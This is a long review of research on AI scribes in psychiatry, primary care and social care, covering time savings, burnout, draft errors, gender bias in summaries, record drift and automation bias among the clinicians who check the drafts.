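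An AI scribe also shifts some of the clinician's work from typing notes to checking them. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that in simulated primary care visits, manual documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But once the clinicians had reviewed and edited the drafts, the whole encounter was not significantly shorter.

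### Time saved in mental health care

These results are hard to apply to mental health care, because its clinicians often see fewer patients and write more about each. A therapist with six sessions a day would save only about two minutes a day if each note took 23 seconds less. But a psychiatrist who spends half an hour on notes and letters after each appointment could save much more.

Ten clinicians at a London clinic, including psychiatrists, a nurse and assistant psychologists, wrote their notes by hand for two weeks and could then use Anathem, an AI scribe, for ten weeks. They recorded on daily time sheets how long they spent on administration for each patient, including the note, the letter to the family doctor and any referrals. The median time per patient fell from 27 minutes to 10. After allowing for differences between clinicians, Stanton and colleagues estimated that documentation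 with Anathem took 45% as long as before.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller saving elsewhere. The clinicians were volunteers, and only eight filled in time sheets, for only about half of the consultations in which they used the software. One clinician accounted for 38% of those consultations. The researchers could not separate quick medication reviews from longer appointments, so a different mix of patients in the two periods might explain part of the change. Anathem's staff collected the usage figures and helped design the templates. Stanton, the lead author, joined Anathem part-time in August 2025, after the pilot ended but before the paper came out.

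The second phase, described in *Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Child and Adolescent Mental Health* (Stanton, Wong and colleagues, 2026), had more clinicians and less impressive results. The 37 clinicians, most of them mental health nurses, worked at three sites and used the tool in 543 of 1,085 appointments. They again reported their own administration time, which was 28% lower on average with the tool. Yet they reported no significant difference in how efficiently they did their administrative work.

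Clinicians' opinions of the notes changed more sharply. In the first phase, they were happy with the accuracy of manual notes in 13% of responses and with the accuracy of Anathem's notes in 92%. In the second, the figures were 85% for manual notes and 69% for Anathem's, although that difference could be due to chance. The first comparison is weak because each clinician rated manual notes once but rated Anathem after every use. The 13% is probably one clinician out of eight, while frequent users could be counted many times in the 92%.

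Talkspace's study is far larger but did not measure documentation time. McCrudden and colleagues, who all work for Talkspace, followed 162 full-time and 1,366 contract therapists who used its scribe, Smart Notes, for more than 286,000 notes in about a year. Full-time therapists went from 15.5 completed sessions a week to 16.5, and contract therapists from 3.91 to 4.06, with no significant change in working hours. But "working hours" meant mainly time spent talking to or messaging clients, so the measure would not show time saved on writing notes. The researchers also acknowledge that caseloads may have been growing anyway, and their analysis of earlier years supports this.

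No randomised trial seems to have reported how much time a scribe saves mental health clinicians in real practice. The Manitoban's *Prioritizing patients over paperwork* describes a planned Canadian trial in which ten psychiatrists will each spend a month with no scribe, a month with a human scribe and a month with an AI scribe, in random order. Including a human scribe can show how much of the benefit comes from handing over the typing. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Investigating ambient voice technology as a tool to increase clinical contact time* describes a project that will use clinical records to find out whether a scribe lets clinicians who treat children and adolescents hold more appointments.

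### Burnout and acceptance

Clinicians with a scribe report less exhaustion, and the improvement looks larger than one would expect from the time savings. In the Wisconsin trial, the average score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose only slightly. In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among DAX users and 0.23 among Nabla users, although the Nabla result was compatible with no effect.

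DAX users felt less exhausted even though they saved no significant time. Perhaps a scribe mostly relieves the strain of listening, remembering and typing at once. But the physicians also knew they had been given a new tool, which may have led them to answer the survey more favourably. The trials cannot separate these explanations.

Studies without a control group differ on whether scribes reduce burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The single-group pilot with the 13.6-minute saving found no significant change in burnout. A review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, concludes that the effect varies so much between studies that a clinic that adopts a scribe might see no improvement.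 It also notes that two products, Abridge and DAX, dominate the research.

For psychiatrists, the evidence is mainly testimony. One in the Dubai study called the scribe "very helpful for the mental health of the psychiatrist", and another had time to ask about past trauma. A third said they might prefer to write their own notes when well rested and use the scribe when work piled up. All eight were using a scribe for the first time, in a quiet simulation centre. Lyrebird Health, which sells a scribe, funded the research, according to its paper *Clinician and patient perspectives on ambient AI in psychiatry* (2026). At Talkspace, about 98% of ratings of Smart Notes were positive, but therapists rated only 6.5% of notes. Therapists who used Smart Notes were no more likely than non-users to recommend Talkspace to a colleague.

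Few patients refuse an AI scribe. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, 22 did in the Wisconsin trial, and three did in the London pilot. But acceptance depends on what the software does. In the study of 103 patients that found self-censoring, 63% were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 43% with AI support for treatment planning and 30% with AI support for diagnosis, according to Roth and Ayers. A patient who agrees to a scribe for note-taking may therefore get a draft diagnosis she would not have been comfortable with.

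## What do AI scribes change in the record, and does care change with it?

AI scribes write longer notes than most doctors do, and those notes seem to record more symptoms. The drafts also contain errors, and in the two studies that counted omissions and hallucinations separately, omissions were more common. The effect on care is much less certain. In a study of 20,302 visits, doctors with an AI scribe recorded fewer depression diagnoses but made about as many prescriptions and referrals. The study's design could not show whether the scribes were the cause.

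### How accurate are the drafts?

The most detailed test in psychiatry comes from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (2026), Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues staged six admission interviews in German, with nurses, junior doctors and volunteers playing the patients. An app called QUIXXS recorded and transcribed each interview, and GPT-4 wrote a report from the transcript. The interviewer also wrote a report, as they would for a real admission. Two raters checked both reports against the recording on 209 yes-or-no items, such as whether the patient drank alcohol or had visual hallucinations.

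On average, the AI report left out 33.5 items that were in the recording, and the interviewer's report left out 6.3. The AI report contained 13.2 items that the recording did not support, compared with 7.0 in the interviewer's, although that difference could be due to chance in such a small sample. The published averages imply that each recording contained roughly 60 of the items, so the AI missed more than half of them and the interviewers missed about a tenth.

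A single mistake could appear in both counts. If a report described a patient's memory as impaired when it was normal, the raters would have counted one missing item and one unsupported item. The interviewers' unsupported items may also include some correct ones, because the raters used the audio as their standard. A psychiatrist might have correctly noted that a patient looked restless, which the raters could not have heard.

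The AI reports were best on plain facts. Gülegen and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a report misses items or includes unsupported ones. The AI reports scored 1.00 for family history but only 0.50 for psychopathology, the German counterpart of the mental status examination, where the interviewers scored 0.94. Although the software had no video, it filled in findings about the patients' movements, many of them wrong.

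Some errors began in the transcript. About 9% of the words were wrong, which is normal for speech recognition, but a few of these errors mattered. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript included only three of the five letters, which made him look impaired. Another said her relationship had ended five to six months ago. The transcript had "years" instead of "months", and the report left out the link between the break-up and her depression.

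Some AI reports contained errors even when the transcript was correct. One patient had switched from sertraline to mirtazapine for his depression and found he slept better, but the AI report gave sleep problems as the reason for the prescription. This is harder to spot than an invented symptom, because the drug and the better sleep were both real. The interviewers made mistakes too. One wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, but the AI report correctly recorded that the patient had not.

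Six staged interviews cannot give a reliable error rate, and Gülegen and colleagues expect the software to do worse with real patients. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, which would probably leave out less of what the patient said but still could not see the patient. One of the four researchers works for the company that develops QUIXXS.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked 31 physicians, none of them psychiatrists, to rate AI-drafted notes from their own patient visits in July and August 2024 (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Of the 356 drafts, 18% had an omission and 11.5% had a hallucination. In 9.3%, the draft misreported something that someone had said. One of these drafts listed an anxiety medication for the patient that the patient's spouse was taking.

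Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often dangerous. The physicians judged that 9 of the 41 hallucinations could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that serious. The physicians rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and did not check them against a recording. They were unlikely to notice when a draft left out something they had forgotten themselves, so the true rate of omissions is probably higher than 18%. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than Taylor and colleagues had asked for.

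Studies disagree about the overall quality of AI notes. NEJM Clinician describes a test led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower in all ten areas, including accuracy and usefulness, according to RT's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. But the review *For the record* describes other research in which reviewers found AI notes thorough and well organised and often preferred them. Raters who never hear the recording cannot tell what a note leaves out, even if they can judge how well organised it is. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated the AI drafts highest for qualities such as clarity and somewhat lower for accuracy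 and thoroughness.

Giving an AI scribe video as well as sound can reduce omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines, with 2,160 details to record. The scribe omitted 10 details with video and 358 with only sound. Without video, its accuracy for the strength and form of the medicines fell from 97% to 28%, presumably because much of that information was on the packaging. A camera would probably help less in psychiatry, because deciding whether a patient is slowed by depression, drowsy from medication or just tired is much harder than reading a label.

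The evidence on therapy sessions is thinner. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025) tested summaries of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a patient's own reasons to change. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote the summaries, and language models scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and respect for the patient's autonomy. ChatGPT's scores for its own summaries were the most accurate, staying within one point of the reference scores. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and a high empathy score would not show whether the summary was factually accurate.

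### Symptoms and care in 20,302 visits

An error in a draft matters most if it changes the patient's care. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes at two large health systems in Massachusetts. They randomly sampled 5,076 annual check-ups between February 2024 and February 2025 in which the doctor used an AI scribe and the patient filled in the PHQ-9. They compared these with three groups of about the same size: visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without a scribe in the year before. They matched the patients on age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses of depression.

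The AI-scribed notes averaged about 13,600 characters, compared with 7,900 for notes that doctors wrote without a scribe in the same period. To measure symptoms, Castro and colleagues had GPT-4o score every note from 0 to 10 in six areas of mental functioning, including negative emotion, thinking, and sleep and arousal. The AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. For negative emotion, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 with none, all within the 1 to 3 range that GPT-4o's instructions defined as mild.

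Castro and colleagues found that the odds of a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without one in the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). They had expected doctors who recorded more symptoms to also do more about them. With a human scribe, the odds were about the same as without one (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). The table gives the unadjusted counts as visits per thousand.

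| Per 1,000 visits | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code for depression | 88 | 116 | 119 | 105 |
| Any antidepressant prescription | 54 | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| New antidepressant prescription | 10 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Mental health referral | 30 | 26 | 30 | 22 |
| At least one diagnosis, prescription or referral | 139 | 166 | 168 | 159 |

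For every thousand visits, 29 fewer ended in a diagnosis code, a referral or a prescription when an AI scribe was used than when one wasn't in the same period. Nearly all of that gap comes from diagnosis codes. Referrals were equally common, and the difference in prescriptions could be due to chance.

In their methods section, Castro and colleagues describe the combined measure as counting new antidepressant prescriptions, but the numbers fit only if it also counted continuing ones. With an AI scribe, diagnosis codes, new prescriptions and referrals add up to at most 128 visits per thousand, while the combined measure is 139. A doctor who renewed a five-year-old prescription therefore counted as having intervened. A missing diagnosis code, in turn, may mean only that the doctor did not list a depression that was already known.

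### Did the scribes cause the difference?

The higher symptom scores could come partly from the way GPT-4o scored the notes. The patients seem to have been equally well, with an average PHQ-9 score of 1.2 in every group. Length alone can't explain the scores, because human scribes wrote the longest notes and theirs scored lower. But a language model may respond to wording. If a patient says that she is a bit tired and not sleeping brilliantly, a doctor might type "doing fine", while a scribe might draft "reports fatigue and disturbed sleep". The second version is more complete and would presumably score higher, even though the patient felt the same. AI-scribed notes also scored 31% to 51% higher than unscribed ones in every area, with the largest increase for movement and physical sensation. Such a broad increase looks more like a general difference in how the notes were written than better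 detection of depression. Castro and colleagues did not have psychiatrists score any of these notes for comparison. They also told GPT-4o to score symptoms "over the past 24 hours", which doesn't suit an annual check-up well.

This problem does not affect the findings about care, because diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals came from the health record. Another possible explanation for those findings is that the patients differed. Despite the matching, 17% of patients in the AI group had a depression diagnosis in the previous two years, compared with 20% of patients seen over the same period without a scribe. Past depression was by far the strongest predictor of a diagnosis, prescription or referral, with an adjusted odds ratio of about 21. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this imbalance accounts for 12 or 13 of the difference of 29 visits per thousand. The remaining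 16 or so correspond to the adjusted odds ratio of 0.83.

The doctors who used scribes may also have differed from those who didn't. The health systems introduced the scribes unevenly, and Castro and colleagues had no information about individual clinicians. If the doctors who took up scribes early already recorded fewer diagnosis codes, the data would look the same without any effect from the scribes. Comparing each doctor's visits before and after they started using a scribe would help settle this.

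Castro and colleagues suggest that automation might make doctors less active, just as pilots lost some of their skill after autopilots were introduced. Doctors with human scribes had also handed over the writing but did not record fewer diagnoses, which counts against a simple version of this idea. Perhaps doctors check a person's work differently from a machine's. Alternatively, a doctor who types her own assessment may add a diagnosis code as she reaches each problem, and a human scribe may remind her to do so, while a finished AI draft may give her no reason to stop and add one. In that case, the AI scribe would change the record but might not change the patient's care.

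The study is therefore weak evidence that scribes make doctors neglect depression. Only 5% of the patients had PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more, the usual sign of at least moderate depression, and the published results do not report their care separately. A trial that assigned scribes at random and followed patients with scores in this range could show whether any went without treatment.

### False entries in social care

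Social workers in Britain have adopted similar tools quickly, and their records can affect where a child lives or how much help a disabled person gets. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how AI affects society, published a study based on 39 interviews. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, writes that it covered 17 local authorities and that one tool was in use in 85 authorities the year before. Most of those interviewed were social workers, and the others were senior managers and technical experts, according to Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, who described the findings in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

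In one case, a draft record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before the record went into the authority's system. Some retellings omit the removal, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the British charity CARE, places the false warnings "in official records". The case shows that a scribe can invent a serious risk, but not that the invention reached anyone's file. If such an entry reached Denise's file, her husband's lawyer could cite it in the custody dispute, and she would find it hard to prove that she had never said what it described.

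Bruff also described less dramatic problems. Some drafts contained the wrong people's names, and others mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker wanted the record to cover the parents' fights and the child's distress. One social worker called the language her tool used to refer to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. None of the social workers believed that errors had stayed in their own records, but some worried about what they saw in their colleagues' records. Local authorities could investigate, but Bruff said their evaluations tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records. Some managers think the records have improved. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the same webinar that case notes had become more detailed and accurate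 since his staff began using a tool called Magic Notes. Parker also accepts that the tools, if used carefully, might do as well as or better than an overstretched social worker. Most records could become fuller even if a few gain a false and damaging entry.

### Different summaries for men and women

Some distortions can't be detected from a single record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from the files of a London local authority and made a second version of each with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four language models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. A fair model should describe Mr and Mrs Smith in the same way, so any consistent difference must come from the model.

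Google's Gemma used 8% more mental health terms and 5% more physical health terms in its summaries for men than in those for women. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". In one pair of summaries, the man was in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, which covers compulsory psychiatric treatment, while the woman's summary left out the Act and said that a specialist nurse managed her care needs.

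Meta's Llama 3, released in the same year, showed no significant differences between men and women. A language model therefore need not introduce gender bias, and a buyer could test for it. But it is unclear which models English local authorities use, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). Rickman tested small, freely available models from 2024 on short written notes, so the results may not apply to current scribes or to psychiatric records.

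To check whether the models had invented problems or left them out, Rickman looked for any of 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. There were only 18 cases across all four models. Gemma had mostly left out women's problems and had rarely made up men's. A social worker who compared Mrs Smith's summary with her notes might find every sentence true, and would see the bias only by comparing the summary with a man's. Rickman argues that women could get less care as a result, because local authorities allocate care according to need. That is plausible, but the study examined only the wording of the summaries and did not track the care anyone received.

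### How a record drifts

Suppose Denise's psychiatrist switches her from sertraline to mirtazapine because she is still depressed. In March, Denise mentions that she sleeps better on the new tablets. The scribe drafts "mirtazapine for sleep problems", the same mistake as in the Charité study, and the psychiatrist signs the note. In June, a model summarises the file for another clinic and writes "insomnia, treated with mirtazapine". A doctor there reads the summary in September and asks Denise how she is sleeping. She says she is sleeping well, so he suggests that she stop the tablets, and his scribe drafts "insomnia resolved". Denise loses her antidepressant because of the error in the first note, although each later document follows reasonably from the one before.

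Drift like this can begin with the wording, because a scribe fits every conversation into the same template and tends to use the same clinical phrases. Castro and colleagues' figures offer some indirect evidence of this. The standard deviation of note length was about a third of the average for AI-scribed notes and nearly two-thirds for notes that doctors wrote without a scribe, so the AI-scribed notes were more alike in length. But their symptom scores varied about as much as those of the other notes, so they had not obviously become more alike in content.

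Standard wording can also leave out details particular to a patient. One patient in the Charité study talked about her studies, a gap in her employment and friends who lived far away. The AI report reduced much of this to "Often feels lonely". University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* describes a paper on the risk that patients' stories get lost in this way, especially those of people whom services already treat badly. The paper reviews risks and does not measure how often this happens.

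In psychiatry, such losses would make it harder to see how a patient changes over time. If Denise talked slowly in March and very fast in June, two psychiatrists writing in their own words would probably mention it. The change would be lost if both AI drafts read "patient reports improved mood." The next reader also learns little from a stock phrase such as "denies suicidal ideation" if it appears in every note, because she can't know whether anyone asked the question carefully. These consequences follow from how psychiatrists use notes, but nobody seems to have measured them in AI-drafted records.

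An AI scribe can record an inference as if it were an observation. The software at the Charité guessed at patients' movements, and the scribe that Bokhari and colleagues tested in Dubai wrongly called a patient "euphoric". Both studies used simulated patients, so they don't show how often such guesses end up in real notes. Once a psychiatrist signs the note, the guess looks like the psychiatrist's own finding. A colleague who later reads that a patient was "euphoric" may consider bipolar disorder and would have no reason to suspect that the word came from a model that never saw the patient.

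Later summaries then repeat the error, and this is the least studied part of the process. Liu and colleagues warn about models that both read and write the record, and Smith and Judeh warn about old errors spreading faster, but both warnings are based on argument rather than measurement. Rickman's results suggest that models summarising existing records invent few diagnoses and are more likely to leave things out. If so, false statements would enter the record mainly when a scribe drafts a note from a conversation, and later summaries would remove the context that might have exposed them. But Rickman's search would not have caught a wrong reason for a real prescription, which is the error in Denise's file.

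No published study seems to have followed psychiatric records through several rounds of AI drafting and summarising, so it is not known whether errors build up or clinicians gradually remove them. Scribes could help remove them, because many clinicians used to copy the last visit's note and change a few lines, while a scribe starts from a new conversation in which the patient may correct a mistake. But the patient can do so only if the subject comes up again, and few doctors ask at every visit why she first started a drug. Even if Denise's psychiatrist discovers the mistake in October and writes a correct note, the wrong ones from March, June and September stay in the file, so the next AI summary will be based on three documents that mention insomnia and one that mentions depression.

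## Do clinicians catch the mistakes in AI drafts?

Clinicians catch some mistakes in AI drafts but miss many. In the experiment that most resembles checking a note, primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with mental health clinicians. Yet nearly every clinic with an AI scribe relies on the person who signs the note, and is legally responsible for it, to correct the draft.

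The public relies on that review too. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked 1,102 carers in England to read about a social worker's visit to a person called Alex. Among those who read that the social worker checked a software summary of the conversation, the share who thought the process provided enough information for a fair decision was 43 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. The gap was about the same for notes that the social worker typed. When the social worker used the summary unchecked, the share who disagreed was 14 points higher than the share who agreed.

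### How automation bias works

Automation bias first drew attention in aviation. Researchers long thought it arose only when people had several tasks at once, such as flying a plane while watching its instruments. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to check. They linked the bias to the mental effort a decision takes.

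The effect was strong in an experiment with older prescribing software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the drug list. Without any alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead, students missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64%. The students had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

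Looking at the evidence may not be enough to catch a mistake. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. In their own experiment, interruptions and more complicated cases made no difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that mental effort drives the bias.

A psychiatrist who uses an AI scribe might sign a false statement or fail to notice an omission. She might also be swayed by the draft's framing. If the draft presents poor sleep as the main problem, she may correct the dose and the dates but still sign a note about insomnia, even though she would have written about depression if she had started from scratch.

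Drafts can also sound too certain. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Several said the software turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one, and one said it presented the clinician's own diagnosis "as if the patient said it". A psychiatry clinician called the drafted assessments "severely lacking", because the work depends on the difference between what patients say and what they may mean. Because these findings come from interviews, they include only the problems that clinicians noticed.

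An AI draft is harder to check when its source is a long conversation. A clinician can check a summary of Denise's referral letter by rereading two pages. To check a note on a 50-minute session, she would have to replay the recording or read perhaps 7,000 words of transcript, so in practice she compares the draft with her memory. This works better for false statements, which she can see on the page, than for omissions. As Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, she has to recall a missing detail unprompted to notice that it was left out. This is harder if she sees several more patients before reviewing her notes.

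Biro also tested two commercial scribes on scripts from 11 real visits, none of them psychiatric. Omissions were again the most common error, making up 88 of the 127 found in 44 drafts.

### Experiments with faulty drafts and advice

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in a Baltimore and Washington area hospital system received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

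Errors may be even easier to miss in a note on a long session, because a reply to a message is short and the physician can reread the message. But this was a simulation, and a psychiatrist might notice a false statement about a patient she has just spent an hour with.

Training clinicians in AI doesn't seem to stop its mistakes from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,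 compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations (adjusted difference 14 points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with wrong advice did worse than they would have with none.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A psychiatrist's confidence that she has checked a draft properly may therefore be an unreliable sign that she has.

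Professional experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Choosing a mammogram category is a much narrower task than checking a psychiatric note. The review describes the idea that fluent, confident text strengthens the tendency to follow wrong suggestions as plausible but untested.

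The literature on mental health clinicians mostly warns that they may miss mistakes in AI drafts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, for example, supports its warning about automation bias with a trial of physicians. Few psychologists trust AI, which may help them catch mistakes. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and those with more favourable views of AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. Participants also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort.

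### What clinicians change before they sign

Most clinicians edit their drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. The final versions contained 28% fewer everyday medical terms and 29% fewer clinical terms, so clinicians probably shortened the drafts considerably. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 left only about 5.5% of their sections unchanged, 28 made much heavier changes, and four changed almost nothing. Some British social workers worried about how carefully their colleagues checked AI drafts.

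In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, emergency doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Adding words can fix an omission, but a false statement usually stays in the note unless someone deletes or rewrites it.

Clinicians can also be quite willing to reject a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages in Dutch. They started from a blank reply 42% of the time, and only a quarter of all their messages kept more than a tenth of the AI's text. But a clinician can write a new reply in a minute or two, while rewriting a psychiatric assessment takes much longer.

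Clinicians mostly edit clinical facts in AI drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes, only two of which were from psychiatry. Forty percent of the edits concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits in more than one group. Only 4% changed how certain a statement sounded. When clinicians do make such changes, they add doubt more often than they remove it, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which suggests that they notice some of the drafts' overconfidence. But editing data include only the problems that clinicians found, and a heavily edited note can still contain a serious error.

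It is still unclear whether clinicians edit less as they get used to a scribe. A fall in editing would be hard to interpret, because the drafts may improve while the clinician's attention fades. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting known errors into a clinician's drafts in her first month with a scribe and again a year later.

### A year of notes: an illustrative calculation

If Denise's psychiatrist signs 1,500 AI-drafted notes a year, the estimated number that still contain an error after her review is 1,500 times the share of drafts with an error, times the share of those errors she misses.

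In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the psychiatrist would receive about 80 such drafts a year. If she missed 67% of them, as the physicians did with the faulty replies, about 53 would stay in the record.

*For the record* cites more hopeful research on older speech-recognition software, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about 12% of them remained. At that miss rate, only about 10 of the 80 faulty drafts would stay in the record. The table also includes error rates of 1%, for an imagined scribe, and 20%, because Taylor and colleagues found that just over 80% of drafts were free from significant errors.

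| Share of drafts with an error | Faulty drafts a year | Left in the record if she misses 12% | Left in the record if she misses 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (imagined better scribe) | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| 5.3% (serious errors) | 80 | 10 | 53 |
| 20% (any significant error) | 300 | 36 | 201 |

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, but the miss rate probably matters most in practice, because its two measured values differ more than fivefold and a clinic can do something about it. A vendor can reduce the error rate, but the benefit may disappear if better drafts make the psychiatrist less careful. If she missed 67% of the errors from the imagined better scribe, ten faulty notes would remain, no fewer than with today's scribe and a careful reviewer.

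None of these rates comes from psychiatry. The 12% figure is probably too low for session notes, because a misheard word often looks odd, while a note that leaves out Denise's overdose may read normally.

Careful checking also uses up the time that a scribe saves. In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 1,500 notes would take about 112 hours. In the UCLA trial, an extra half-minute of checking per note would have cancelled the saving from the faster scribe.

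### Human notes and tired clinicians

Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, 51% of 3,131 mental health patients reported an error in their record, and 35% reported an omission. In the United States, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, found that one in five patients who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. Some of these reports may be disagreements, for instance from a patient who rejects a diagnosis, but it would still be unfair to compare AI drafts with a perfect human note.

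A tired psychiatrist who types her last three notes at nine in the evening may forget as much as an AI scribe would leave out, and clinicians in the Wisconsin trial reported less exhaustion with a scribe. But if she is still tired when she uses one, she may check its draft less well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists under time pressure accepted wrong AI advice no more often than usual, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further from the truth.

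To settle the question, researchers would have to compare notes that psychiatrists wrote themselves with AI drafts that psychiatrists had corrected and signed. In the Veterans Health Administration test, human notes scored higher than AI drafts, but the drafts were uncorrected.

### How clinics could make review stronger

Roth and Ayers advise psychiatrists to write down their own observations before opening the draft. This has the most support of the proposed remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that summarises the research, notes that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, though in some cases they still rely on it too much. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong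 advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% understates the danger of wrong advice because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

Clinicians can form their own view first and still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says that psychologists build expertise by working through difficult cases themselves, and may lose it if AI does this for them.

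A psychiatrist might need only two or three lines on how the patient looked and moved, what she thinks is wrong, and how worried she is. These lines would help her notice an invented observation or a missing suicide assessment, but not a wrong dose.

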